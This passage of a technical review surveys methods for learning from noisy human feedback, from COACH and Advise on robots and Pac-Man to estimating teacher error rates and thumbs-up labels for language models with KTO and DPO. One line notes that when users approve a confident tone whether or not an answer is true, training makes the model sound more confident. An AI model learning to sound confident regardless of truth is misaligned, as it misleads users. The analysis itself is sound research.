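The learner acted too quickly for anyone to label each movement, so it kept an *eligibility trace*, a running total of the gradients from recent actions that fades with every step. It multiplied this trace by the feedback. After +1 or −1, the trace faded by half in about half a second, so only the last few movements got much credit. After +4, it took nearly four minutes to fade by half, which let the trainer reward a long sequence at once.

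The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. It learned to follow a ball, to approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near, to hide from it, and to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For the last behaviour, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then rewarded the whole approach with +4. With TAMER, the robot learned only the first three.

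TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. Because the later reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely. These demonstrations show that COACH can work on a real robot, but they used a single trainer who knew how the algorithm works, so they don't show how well it suits ordinary people.

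*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that takes only screen images as input. Two of the researchers trained the resulting system, Deep COACH, in Minecraft. It learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 labels. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many labels before its behaviour changed, and it stopped often while patrolling. The original COACH, which used a simpler policy, did poorly on both tasks.

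The trainers gave Deep COACH fewer labels as it improved, and most of their labels for the gold-block task were negative. Both patterns fit the advantage model, but these trainers had designed the algorithm and knew they could safely stop giving labels.

Deep COACH also reuses old labels, which is a problem if their meaning depends on when the teacher gave them. It stores each label with up to ten recent steps and replays it later. On each replay, it multiplies an action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the learner took it. If the probability of moving left has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, an old label approving that move has only a third of its original weight, but it still pushes the learner towards a move that the teacher would now criticise.

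### What changing labels do to the label balance

Suppose a teacher labeled the move left "right" six times while the learner was a beginner, and has labeled it "wrong" four times since. The label balance is now 2. With C at 0.8, the version of Advise that judges each move separately gives a 0.94 probability that left is intended, although the teacher now rejects it.

This needn't mislead Advise forever. Up is the best move in the last-pellet state, so its advantage never falls below zero, and a teacher who labels by advantage will label it "wrong" only by mistake. If the learner tries up often enough, up's balance will overtake left's. Until then, the version of Advise that assumes a single intended move will favour left.

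A designer could make old labels count for less, for example by multiplying the balance by 0.8 before adding each new label. The designer could also assume that the target can change. The last column below is calculated with an assumed 10% chance, before each label, that left has switched between intended and not intended.

| Labels on left so far | Ordinary balance | Old labels discounted | Changing target |
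|---|---|---|---|
| Six "right" | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Then one "wrong" | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Then two "wrong" | 0.996 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Then three "wrong" | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Then four "wrong" | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Both repairs make the learner react faster, but they also increase the harm from mistaken labels. With a changing target, two accidental "wrong" labels in a row are enough to make the learner treat a good move as bad. Discounting also limits the learner's confidence, because the balance can never exceed 5 however many labels agree.

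Both also treat the early praise as out of date, but it still shows that left is better than mostly running into the ghost. The later criticism shows that left is worse than mostly going up. If up is best and right is worst, all ten labels are correct.

A learner could keep this information by treating each label as a comparison with V^π at the time. It knows its own past policies, so it could calculate V^π under each candidate reward and use it as the standard in the curve described earlier for teachers with a standard. This would work only if the teacher had an accurate idea of what the learner was doing at each stage.

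Other evidence suggests that teachers' standards change. *Pref-GUIDE* proposes that people first reward a learner for trying things and later expect it to pursue the goal. It warns that a network trained to predict their scores may learn unstably, and uses preferences instead. Comparing only scores given close together would help, since the standard would have little time to change between them. But ordinary inconsistency could also explain the uneven scores behind this proposal.

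### Training by successive approximation

Teachers may also change their standards on purpose, as in the 2013 reviewer's example of the rat and the chain. Psychologists call this *successive approximation*. The reviewer called the resulting labels systematically inconsistent and said an expert trainer might well give them.

Advise never discards a label, which Griffith and colleagues overlook when they reply that such labels would only guide exploration. If the teacher has praised the learner six times for going near the chain, that praise still multiplies the odds in favour of the action by 4,096 at C = 0.8. The learner's own policy would have to favour other actions strongly enough to outweigh the praise, or the teacher would have to cancel it with six "wrong" labels.

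### Judging progress or judging the move

Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that people give similar feedback whether they think the learner can learn or believe they are critiquing a fixed performance. This seems to be evidence against the idea that people adapt their labels to the learner.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students give feedback on a TAMER learner playing Tetris. They told 27 students that the learner would learn from their feedback, and 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learner. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and learners trained on it performed about equally well. The Bayes factors in favour of no difference were 4.67 for frequency and 4.28 for performance, which is substantial but not overwhelming evidence.

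This doesn't contradict the dog experiment, because Knox and colleagues compared how often people responded, not whether they praised or criticised the same action. Both groups also believed they were watching a learner that was improving, so both could have judged each move against its recent play. The result does suggest that people can give useful feedback without believing they are teaching.

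In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues made some learners choose worse moves whenever the teacher's feedback became less frequent. Loftin and colleagues cite this as evidence that a learner's mistakes can draw more feedback. But the increase appeared only after the researchers excluded teachers whose learners played badly, and even then it was marginally significant (p < 0.1).

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the dog experiment, but newer studies address related questions. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) found that people teach differently depending on whether the robot makes errors. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies whether users can tell if their feedback has improved a policy, which they would have to do to reward improvement. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accepts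 the advantage interpretation on the basis of the 2017 work but doesn't assume it applies to other kinds of feedback.

A better test would show everyone the same clip of a learner taking the detour to the left. Beforehand, half the participants would watch it play badly and half would watch it play well, with no description of its skill. Within each half, some would believe that it learned from their labels and others that it was a finished program. The main explanations predict different results:

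- If labels are verdicts on the move alone, all four groups should give similar labels.
- If people automatically compare the move with earlier play, those who saw bad play should be more generous, whatever they believe about learning.
- If people change their standards as a teaching strategy, that difference should appear only among those who think the learner can learn.

Another group could watch a learner that always goes left. Under the advantage model, these people should stay silent, but if they compare the move with the best one, they should criticise it. To separate changing standards from fatigue, the researchers could replace a skilled learner with a beginner late in the session. Teachers who were just tired would stay quiet, but teachers who judge moves against the learner's current behaviour should start praising the detour again.

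## Whether the error rate can be known, and whether it is constant

Every probability that Advise computes depends on C, but a designer usually has to guess its value. Griffith and colleagues tested how a wrong guess affects learning. Their simulated teacher labelled half of all moves with a true consistency of 0.8, and they set the learner's C to 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0.

When C was set to 0.55, the learner improved about as slowly in both Pac-Man and Frogger as it did with no teacher, because each label had only a seventh of its proper weight. It improved faster with C set to 1.0 than with the true value.

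The overestimate probably helped by cutting exploration short. As C approaches 1, the feedback policy puts nearly all its probability on the move with the highest label balance. If the teacher is right 80% of the time and labels half of all moves, that is soon the intended move. Mistakes don't last long either when labels are this frequent. If one mistaken "right" gives a bad move the highest balance, the learner repeats that move until further labels bring its balance back to zero, which takes 1.7 labels on average. That is about three visits to the state if the teacher labels half of all moves, but about 170 if the teacher labels one in a hundred.

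Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. They recommend using the closest overestimate of the true value, but a designer who doesn't know that value can't tell which overestimate is closest. A value on the wrong side of one half does the most damage because the learner then treats praise as criticism.

### What the labels alone can show

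Suppose a move has received k "right" labels and w "wrong" ones, and the learner has no idea whether the move is right. To see what these labels imply about C, it can add up the two possibilities:

probability of the labels = ½ × C^k (1 − C)^w + ½ × (1 − C)^k C^w

Replacing C with 1 − C only swaps the two terms, so the total stays the same. A teacher who is right 80% of the time about one policy produces the same labels as a teacher who is right 20% of the time about the opposite policy, so we can't distinguish the two however many labels we collect.

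| Labels on one move | Values of C that make them most probable |
|---|---|
| One "right" | All values equally |
| Two "right" | 0 or 1 |
| One "right", one "wrong" | 0.5 |
| Three "right", one "wrong" | 0.5 |
| Four "right", one "wrong" | 0.21 or 0.79 |
| Eight "right", two "wrong" | 0.20 or 0.80 |

An estimate of C from one move is very unreliable. A single label gives no information about C, because its probability is one half for every value of C. Two matching labels make the estimate 0 or 1, although a teacher with C = 0.8 gives two matching labels 68% of the time.

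A learner can estimate the error rate better by combining labels from many moves than by using one move. If each label is correct with probability C and the errors are independent, two labels on the same move match with probability C² + (1 − C)², whether or not the move is right. A learner that finds 68% of such pairs matching can conclude that C is 0.8 or 0.2. Repeated labels therefore show how far C is from one half, but not whether it is above or below.

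### Finding out which side of one half

The simplest way to choose between 0.8 and 0.2 is to assume that people are right more often than wrong. The designer could also have the teacher label some moves already known to be right or wrong. If C is 0.8, an estimate from 100 such labels would typically be off by about four percentage points. This method works even if the teacher labels each move only once, but it assumes that the teacher is equally accurate on the other moves, which may be harder to judge.

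Knowing that only one move in four is right also breaks the symmetry. If the learner tries moves at random, a teacher with C = 0.8 will praise 35% of them, while a teacher with C = 0.2 will praise 65%. However, this inference can be badly wrong for a generous teacher. The one described earlier, who answers "right" to 95% of intended moves and 40% of unintended ones, praises 54% of random moves. A learner that used only the share of praise would estimate C at 0.43 and start reversing the labels, although 69% of them are correct.

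The learner's own experience also provides evidence about C. If the points strongly suggest that a move is right and the teacher keeps calling it right, C is probably above one half.

### Estimating C during training

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to estimate C as the learner trains, for several teachers at once. They use expectation–maximisation, as I-SABL does for silence rates, and take the learner's own policy as the prior for which move is right. When the learner makes a move, the method does the following for each teacher:

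1. Start with C = 0.5.
2. Calculate P, the probability that the move is the right one, by multiplying the learner's own policy by the feedback policy for the current value of C.
3. Update C to the expected share of correct labels on that move. Each "right" is correct with probability P and each "wrong" with probability 1 − P, so the new C = (P × number of "right" + (1 − P) × number of "wrong") ÷ (number of labels).
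4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.
5. Shift the running estimate of the teacher's consistency towards this result.

Suppose the teacher has labelled the move "up" right four times and wrong once in the last-pellet state, and hasn't labelled the other moves. The table shows the estimates for a learner whose policy gives "up" a probability of 0.7 and for one whose policy gives it 0.2.

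| Round | Own policy gives up 0.7 | Own policy gives up 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Final | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Both columns have the same labels and differ only in the learner's experience. A learner that has won mostly by going left will infer from these labels that the teacher is wrong four times in five.

A learner with no experience has a similar problem. If it gives each of four moves a 0.25 probability of being right and receives a single "right" label, its estimate of how often labels are correct falls to 0.25, then 0.10, and eventually to zero. This happens because a random move is probably wrong, so a label calling it right looks like a mistake.

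In the fifth step, Yamagata and colleagues limit the damage by giving each result a weight, which is the number of labels in the state multiplied by the sum of the sizes of its Q-values. The Q-values start at zero, so results from states the learner knows nothing about have no weight. This is only a rough measure of experience, and they note that it wouldn't work if the Q-values started at another value.

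They also reduce the weight of the running estimate by 2% at every update so that the method can follow a teacher whose consistency changes. If new results all have similar weights, then after many updates each one moves the estimate about 2% of the way toward that result, and the estimate mostly reflects the last 50 or so results.

### Eight teachers of different quality

The method combines teachers by multiplying their feedback policies, each with its own estimated C. Yamagata and colleagues tested this on the small Pac-Man board with eight simulated teachers, with consistencies evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher labelled 20% of moves. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games, all eight estimates converged to the true values, and the learner improved faster than one without labels or one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher.

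When each of the eight teachers labels a move once, a learner that knows every teacher's C gains an average of 4.3 in the log-odds of the correct answer. A learner that assumes a C of 0.8 for every teacher gains only 1.1, because labels from teachers whose C is below one half lower the log-odds on average.

Yamagata and colleagues also tested the teachers one at a time. Labels helped more the further a teacher's C was from one half. Teachers at 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful, because the method reverses the labels of a teacher who is usually wrong. Fixing C at 0.8 instead of estimating it severely harmed performance when that value was wrong.

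A low estimate of the teacher's accuracy can mean that the teacher has confused the two keys and is reliably wrong, but it can also mean that the teacher and the points favour different behaviour. If the teacher wants Pac-Man to keep away from the ghost even when this loses points, the method may rate the teacher as unreliable and reverse sincere labels. The estimate measures how well the labels agree with what the learner has learned from the points, which equals accuracy only if the points represent the intended policy. Yamagata and colleagues recognise this, and suggest checking the reward function as well as the teacher when the estimate is low.

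An earlier version of the method shows another problem with the estimate. In *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) used it on a wrist-worn device that recognises activities such as walking and sitting. The learner had to choose between two ways of processing the data, one of which used more power. The teachers were two programs on a home computer, one using infrared motion sensors and the other using cameras that also measure depth.

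The estimated consistency of both teachers rose during training and ended slightly higher for the cameras. Yamagata and colleagues attribute the rise to the learner, whose own experience increasingly agreed with the feedback. A rising estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher is getting better.

### Comparing teachers with one another

With at least three teachers, a learner can estimate consistency without any points and without repeated labels from the same person. Let m be a teacher's margin over chance, 2C − 1. If two teachers err independently, they give the same label to a move with probability

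½ × (1 + m₁ × m₂)

Suppose teachers X and Y agree on 74% of moves, X and Z on 58%, and Y and Z on 56%. The products of their margins are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve X and dividing by the third gives the square of X's margin: 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64. The margin is 0.8, so X's consistency is 0.9. The same calculation gives consistencies of 0.8 for Y and 0.6 for Z.

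The symmetry remains, because consistencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same rates of agreement. But the learner can now resolve it for the whole group by knowing that one of the three is better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published a more general model of this kind in 1979, for clinicians who give different answers about the same patients. It treats each patient's true answer as hidden and describes each clinician by a table of how often they give each answer for each possible true answer. Expectation–maximisation then estimates both the true answers and the tables.

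For right-or-wrong labels, each teacher's table would need two numbers: the chance of praise for a right move and the chance of praise for a wrong one. The model can therefore describe a generous teacher, which a single C can't. It also fits each teacher's table to all the labels together, whereas Yamagata and colleagues estimate C separately for each move and average the results, so they can get extreme estimates from moves with few labels. However, their method works while the learner is still training and also uses the points.

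Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz studied the same problem in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020). Their algorithm, REPaIR, estimates corrections to imperfect feedback over time, so the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how good each source is.

### Estimating flipped answers in comparisons

A recent study of comparisons shows how much such an estimate can depend on the rest of the model. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked researchers which of two crystals had the flatter "band", a feature of its electrons' energy levels. They trained a network to assign each crystal a hidden reward, and allowed for the possibility that some recorded answers were the reverse of what the person preferred:

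probability of the recorded answer = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

Here p is the probability of that answer without any reversals. It depends on the difference in reward between the two crystals. The network that learned from labels on a robot arm used the same formula, with C in place of 1 − ε.

When p is one half, the formula gives one half for every ε, so close calls carry no information about ε. The estimate depends entirely on surprising answers to comparisons where p is far from one half. If the model gives an answer only a 5% chance and 5% of answers are reversed, there is a 50% chance that this answer is a reversal. As with C, the method has to assume that ε is below one half because of the symmetry.

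Okabe and colleagues checked their method on 2,714 comparisons whose answers came from a numerical score, after reversing a known share of those answers. They also repeated the analysis using a common approximation of how strongly this type of crystal-generating model favours one crystal over another.

| Share of answers reversed | Estimate with their method | Estimate with the approximation |
|---|---|---|
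| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |
| Unknown (experts' answers) | 5.0% | 20.0% |

The method estimates an error rate of 5.0% for the experts, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The check supports this estimate over the approximation's 20%, since the approximation was too high by about 20 percentage points every time. But both figures come from the same 3,504 answers. If a model represents people's preferences poorly, it will count many of their deliberate answers as mistakes.

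### A mistake that the teacher repeats

All these methods share Advise's assumption that errors are independent, so they can be badly wrong when a teacher keeps repeating the same mistake. Suppose a teacher misjudges one move in ten and always gives the same label for the same move, so that 90% of the labels are correct. If the teacher calls a move "wrong" five times, Advise with C = 0.9 gives odds of 59,049 to 1 against the move being right, a probability of about 0.00002. The correct probability is 0.1, because the last four labels only repeat the first.

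The difference matters most when the learner combines the labels with its own experience. Evidence of 9 to 1 from the points would bring the move back to even odds if the learner used the correct probability, but with the Advise figure it would need evidence of 59,049 to 1, and nine times more for each further label.

Repeated labels also make the estimate of C worse. This teacher always gives the same move the same label, so a learner that estimates C from how often labels match will conclude that C is 1 and that the teacher never makes mistakes, even if some of the labels are wrong.

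Real teachers presumably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose the teacher has the wrong belief about 10% of moves and also presses the wrong key 5% of the time. Let b be the probability that the teacher believes the move is right, which the Advise formula gives if C is 0.95. The flip formula then converts belief into rightness:

probability that the move is right = 0.1 + 0.8 × b

Overall, 86% of this teacher's labels are correct. The table compares this calculation with Advise at C = 0.86 for a move that has received only "right" labels.

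| Number of "right" labels | Advise | Allowing for mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

A second label nearly rules out a slip of the finger, but more repeats can't raise the probability above 0.90. The teacher would do better to label moves that don't have labels yet.

### What can correct a mistaken belief

Another teacher who doesn't share the mistake can correct it. Suppose one teacher calls a move "wrong" five times, two others each call it "right" once, and each teacher has an independent 10% chance of a mistaken belief about it. If the learner counts one vote per teacher, the odds are 9 to 1 that the move is right, but if it treats all seven labels as independent, the odds are 729 to 1 that the move is wrong.

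The outcome of the move can also correct the mistake, if the learner still tries the move often enough to see what follows. This is another reason to give every move a small minimum probability.

The learner could also try to model what the teacher has misunderstood. Cederborg and colleagues cite Breazeal and colleagues, who modelled which parts of a scene a teacher could see and interpreted the teacher's comments as referring to those parts. A teacher could also misunderstand the rules. In Cederborg and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the ghost never turns back to the square it has just left, so following closely behind it is safe. A teacher who didn't know this might label every such move "wrong".

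A learner could test whether the teacher wrongly believes that the ghost can turn back. It would compute the best policy for a game in which the ghost can turn back, and check whether that policy fits the labels better than the best policy for the real game. If it does, this one false belief would explain mistakes in many states, and the learner could disregard the teacher's labels on moves behind the ghost and still trust the others.

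However, the same labels could come from a teacher who knows the rules and dislikes seeing Pac-Man so close to the ghost. In that case the learner should follow the labels. To tell the difference, it would need other evidence, such as the teacher's prediction of what the ghost will do next.

A simpler option is to estimate a separate C for each group of states. Yamagata and colleagues suggest this as a way to detect a teacher who is unreliable only in certain situations, but they haven't tested it. It would also help with teachers who make more errors when moves are close in value. But each estimate would rest on fewer labels.

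### When several teachers make the same mistake

Adding teachers doesn't help reveal errors that come from a belief they all share. If two teachers with error rates e₁ and e₂ err independently, they should disagree on a fraction e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the questions. With error rates of 20% each, that is 32%. If they disagree less often than this, some of their errors have a common cause.

Okabe and colleagues applied this test to ten experts who each judged the same 200 pairs of crystals. They counted an answer as an error if it contradicted their own numerical score for flat bands. The experts' majority agreed with the score on 83% of the crystal pairs where both had a clear preference. In 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the two disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were independent.

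That count could be misleading, because some comparisons are hard for everyone, and experts would err on the same ones even without a shared belief. Okabe and colleagues therefore simulated experts who found the same comparisons hard but otherwise erred independently. In 4% to 9% of simulations, at least 44 of the 45 pairs also disagreed less than predicted, so the count isn't strong evidence. The size of the shortfall is better evidence, because it averaged 7.5 percentage points for the real experts and 3.6 in the simulations, and none of the 400 simulations reached 7.5.

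Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score leaves out. They found, for example, that the experts favour bands that are flat over only part of their length, which the score rejects. In this case the "errors" were probably in the score. But the test shows only that the answers have something in common. Teachers who had all misunderstood the ghost's rules would give the same result, and a learner that estimated their consistency from how often they agree would rate them too highly.

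### Attention and pay

The error rate also depends on how hard the teacher is looking. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this for comparisons:

log-odds of choosing the first option = default + attention × (value of the first − value of the second)

The default covers habits such as favouring whichever option comes first. If people choose two options equally often, the options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that people didn't notice. Xing proves that the answers alone can't separate value, attention and defaults, because any set of values fits the data if the defaults are free to vary. Halving the attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of answers needed to tell which option is better.

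Error rates can differ greatly between people. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Participants' sensitivity, the number that multiplies the difference in value, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Without a default, the least sensitive participant would be right 61% of the time on the smallest difference, and the most sensitive 94%. Eyesight and effort also affect these figures, so attention may explain only part of the gap.

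People took 2.2 seconds on average to answer when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times carried information about the size of the difference. A single response time carried only 0.035 bits of this information, but a single answer carried almost none (0.0001 bits).

Xing's results don't directly apply to right-or-wrong labels, but such labels can have the same problem. Suppose a teacher pays attention to half of the moves and labels those correctly 95% of the time, but guesses on the rest. On average, 72.5% of the labels are right. A learner that could tell which labels were attentive would get about three times as much evidence from each of them as one that assumed 72.5% accuracy for every label. Response times might help identify the attentive labels, but a slow answer can mean either careful thought or a hard question.

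Pay affects attention too. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study people who check answers suggested by an AI system. This is a more general setting than labelling a learner's moves, although a teacher who confirms or corrects suggested labels would fit it. The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the person misses it. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the person catches a mistake with probability q,

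error rate = p × (1 − q)

When an AI is almost always right, a worker paid for correct answers gains little by checking it. Yin and colleagues prove that, to keep workers checking at a given level, any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as p approaches zero. If the payment is proportional to accuracy and the worker cares only about average earnings, it has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

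In the simplest example, a worker's chance of catching an AI's mistake equals the worker's effort, and the cost of that effort is half its square. If the employer pays R for each correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability p, the worker chooses an effort of R × p. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 2.5 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

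Yin and colleagues propose planting deliberate mistakes in a random share of the tasks and paying a bonus for catching them. With mistakes planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the worker in this example chooses an effort of 0.5 however good the AI is, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task. The planted tasks also let the employer measure how often people catch mistakes. Both uses require that workers can't recognise the planted tasks, and Yin and colleagues note that the planted mistakes need to resemble natural ones.

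When the AI is good, the few errors left are mostly AI mistakes that nobody caught. If all the teachers use the same AI, they will tend to get the same questions wrong, so adding teachers or repeating questions will help less than the low error rate suggests.

### Labels from brain signals

A learner can also get labels without the teacher pressing a key. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce an *error-related potential*, a brief change in electrical activity that scalp electrodes can detect. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The signal is weak compared with the brain's other activity, so a program has to filter the recording and then decide whether it contains an error response.

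This divides the error rate into two parts. The person may misjudge the action, and the decoder may misread the person. If the person judges correctly with probability J and the decoder reads the judgement correctly with probability D, the label is correct when both succeed or both fail:

C = J × D + (1 − J) × (1 − D)

If a person judges actions correctly with probability J = 0.95 and the decoder reads those judgments correctly with probability D = 0.8, a label is correct with probability C = 0.77. Researchers can measure D by showing people actions that are obviously right or wrong and counting how often the decoder's output matches the correct answer. People rarely misjudge such actions, so J is close to 1 and nearly all the errors come from the decoder. These tests don't measure how often people will misjudge harder actions in the real task.

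A decoder that works well for one person may not work for another. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) accounts for this, using recordings from twelve people who watched a robot. The researchers trained each person's decoder only on recordings from the other eleven, so its accuracy on that person shows how well it would work for someone new.

For each action, their decoder gives the probability of an error response, which they include in the learner's reward. A version of Advise could use these probabilities to weight each label separately. If the probabilities are accurate and the decoder's training data contained as many errors as correct actions, an output of 0.95 would change the log-odds by 2.94, and one of 0.60 by 0.41. If the training data contained unequal numbers of each, the learner would first have to remove the decoder's prior, as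 in the full product rule. It would also need to allow for the person's own mistakes.

A decoder's error rate may change during training, even if it was measured carefully. Poole and Lee explain that the size of another brain response, the P300, depends on how rare its trigger is. If error responses behave similarly, they will change as the learner makes fewer mistakes, and the researchers will have to measure the decoder's accuracy again.

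## Approval labels on the outputs of language models

Chatbots collect right-or-wrong feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the model of noisy labels is easy to apply to this feedback. The prompt, along with any earlier conversation, is the state, the response is the action, and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the label. The language model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

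The table of label balances doesn't work for language models. Pac-Man has four moves in each state, but even a short answer from a language model can take an astronomical number of forms. Two people who ask the same question will usually get differently worded answers, so nearly every response has one label or none. If one response got a thumbs-up, the version of Advise that judges each action separately would learn nothing about another response that differed by a single word.

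A network therefore has to pool labels across responses, as the robot arm's network did across states. If 1,000 answers include a worked example and users approve of 700 of them, the network can learn that people tend to like worked examples, even though each answer has at most one label. Accidental clicks largely cancel out because they are as likely on one kind of answer as another. But if users approve of a confident tone whether or not the answer is true, more labels only reinforce the network's tendency to sound confident.

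### Training on unpaired approvals

Many methods for training language models on human feedback need comparisons between responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, however, applies to a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that uses such unpaired labels. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

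KTO keeps a frozen copy of the original model and measures how much training has changed the probability of a response y to a prompt x:

r = ln( probability of y under the current model ÷ probability of y under the frozen copy )

The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the responses that the current model would write. With S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, each labelled response has a value:

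value after a thumbs-up = λ_D × S( β × (r − z₀) )

value after a thumbs-down = λ_U × S( β × (z₀ − r) )

loss = average of (λ − value), where λ is λ_D or λ_U to match the label

Minimising the loss makes approved responses more probable and disapproved ones less probable, both relative to the reference point. The designer chooses β, which is often 0.1, and the two weights. If there are ten disapprovals for every approval, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15.

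The reference point in KTO reflects an assumption that people judge a response against everything else the model might have written. This comparison resembles the advantage in COACH. Calculating the reference point exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates one value for a whole batch of examples by pairing each prompt with a response to a different prompt.

The loss has no term for the error rate, so any tolerance of mistakes comes from the shape of S, which is nearly flat at both ends. The table shows how strongly one thumbs-up pushes up a response's log-probability, relative to the start of training, when r − z₀ is zero. The last column is for a loss based on the logarithm of S, as in DPO.

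| r − z₀ | Push under KTO | Push under a logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 3% | 199% |
| −20 | 42% | 176% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| +20 | 42% | 24% |
| +50 | 3% | 1% |

If z₀ is zero, a value of −50 for a 100-token response means that each token has become about 39% less probable on average. The other labels have trained the model to avoid such responses, so this thumbs-up may well be a mistake. KTO nearly ignores it, while the logarithmic loss gives such labels the most weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this as one reason KTO copes with noisy data, but they warn that the method may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from. The protection takes time to develop, because every label has its full effect at the start of training. KTO can later discount a wrong label only if most of the labels on similar responses are right.

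Their experimental evidence on noise is indirect. Replacing S with its logarithm lowered one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53.5 to 42.5, but they didn't vary the number of mistaken labels in that comparison. They also used KTO to train Mistral-7B on only one response per prompt. The resulting model beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. Each figure had a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test shows that KTO can work without pairs but not that it is better than DPO.

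Ethayarajh and colleagues inferred most of their approval labels from existing comparisons, counting each winner as approved and each loser as disapproved, an assumption they call naive. The loser's label is wrong if both responses were good, and the winner's label is wrong if both were bad.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. But nobody in 2025 or 2026 seems to have published a test of KTO with deliberately flipped labels, so the claim that it tolerates noise remains largely theoretical.

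The closest recent evidence comes from *TUR-DPO* (2026), which tested DPO after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of training pairs. DPO's win rate on GSM8K fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2% with 10% of pairs swapped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%. A variant that gives uncertain pairs less weight fell from 62.8% to 51.3% over the same range. Reducing the influence of doubtful labels therefore seems to help, although KTO does this in a different way.

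### What noise does to a 0/1 reward

A designer can also treat each label as a reward, 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and train the model by reinforcement learning. Let p be the false-approval rate, the chance that a bad response earns a 1. Let q be the false-rejection rate, the chance that a good response earns a 0. The expected rewards are

good response: 1 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 1 − q

bad response: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

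difference: 1 − p − q

With perfect labels, the difference is 1. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, a good response earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.1, so the difference shrinks to 0.7. Good responses earn more as long as p + q is below 1. At exactly 1 the labels are useless, and above 1 bad responses earn more. If both rates equal ε, the difference is 1 − 2ε, or 2C − 1, which is also the average change in the label balance per label.

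Uneven error rates are not a problem in themselves here. The generous teacher described earlier has a p of 0.40 and a q of 0.05, so the difference, 1 − p − q, is 0.55.

The calculation extends from single responses to whole models. If a model gives good responses a fraction g of the time, its average reward is p + (1 − p − q) × g, so the model with the highest noisy reward is also the most accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the underlying relation for single responses. The relation requires p and q to be the same for every prompt and response.

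Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how much such noise slows learning under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm has the model write several responses to each prompt. It scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, then makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. The average gap in score between good and bad responses becomes

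(1 − p − q) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

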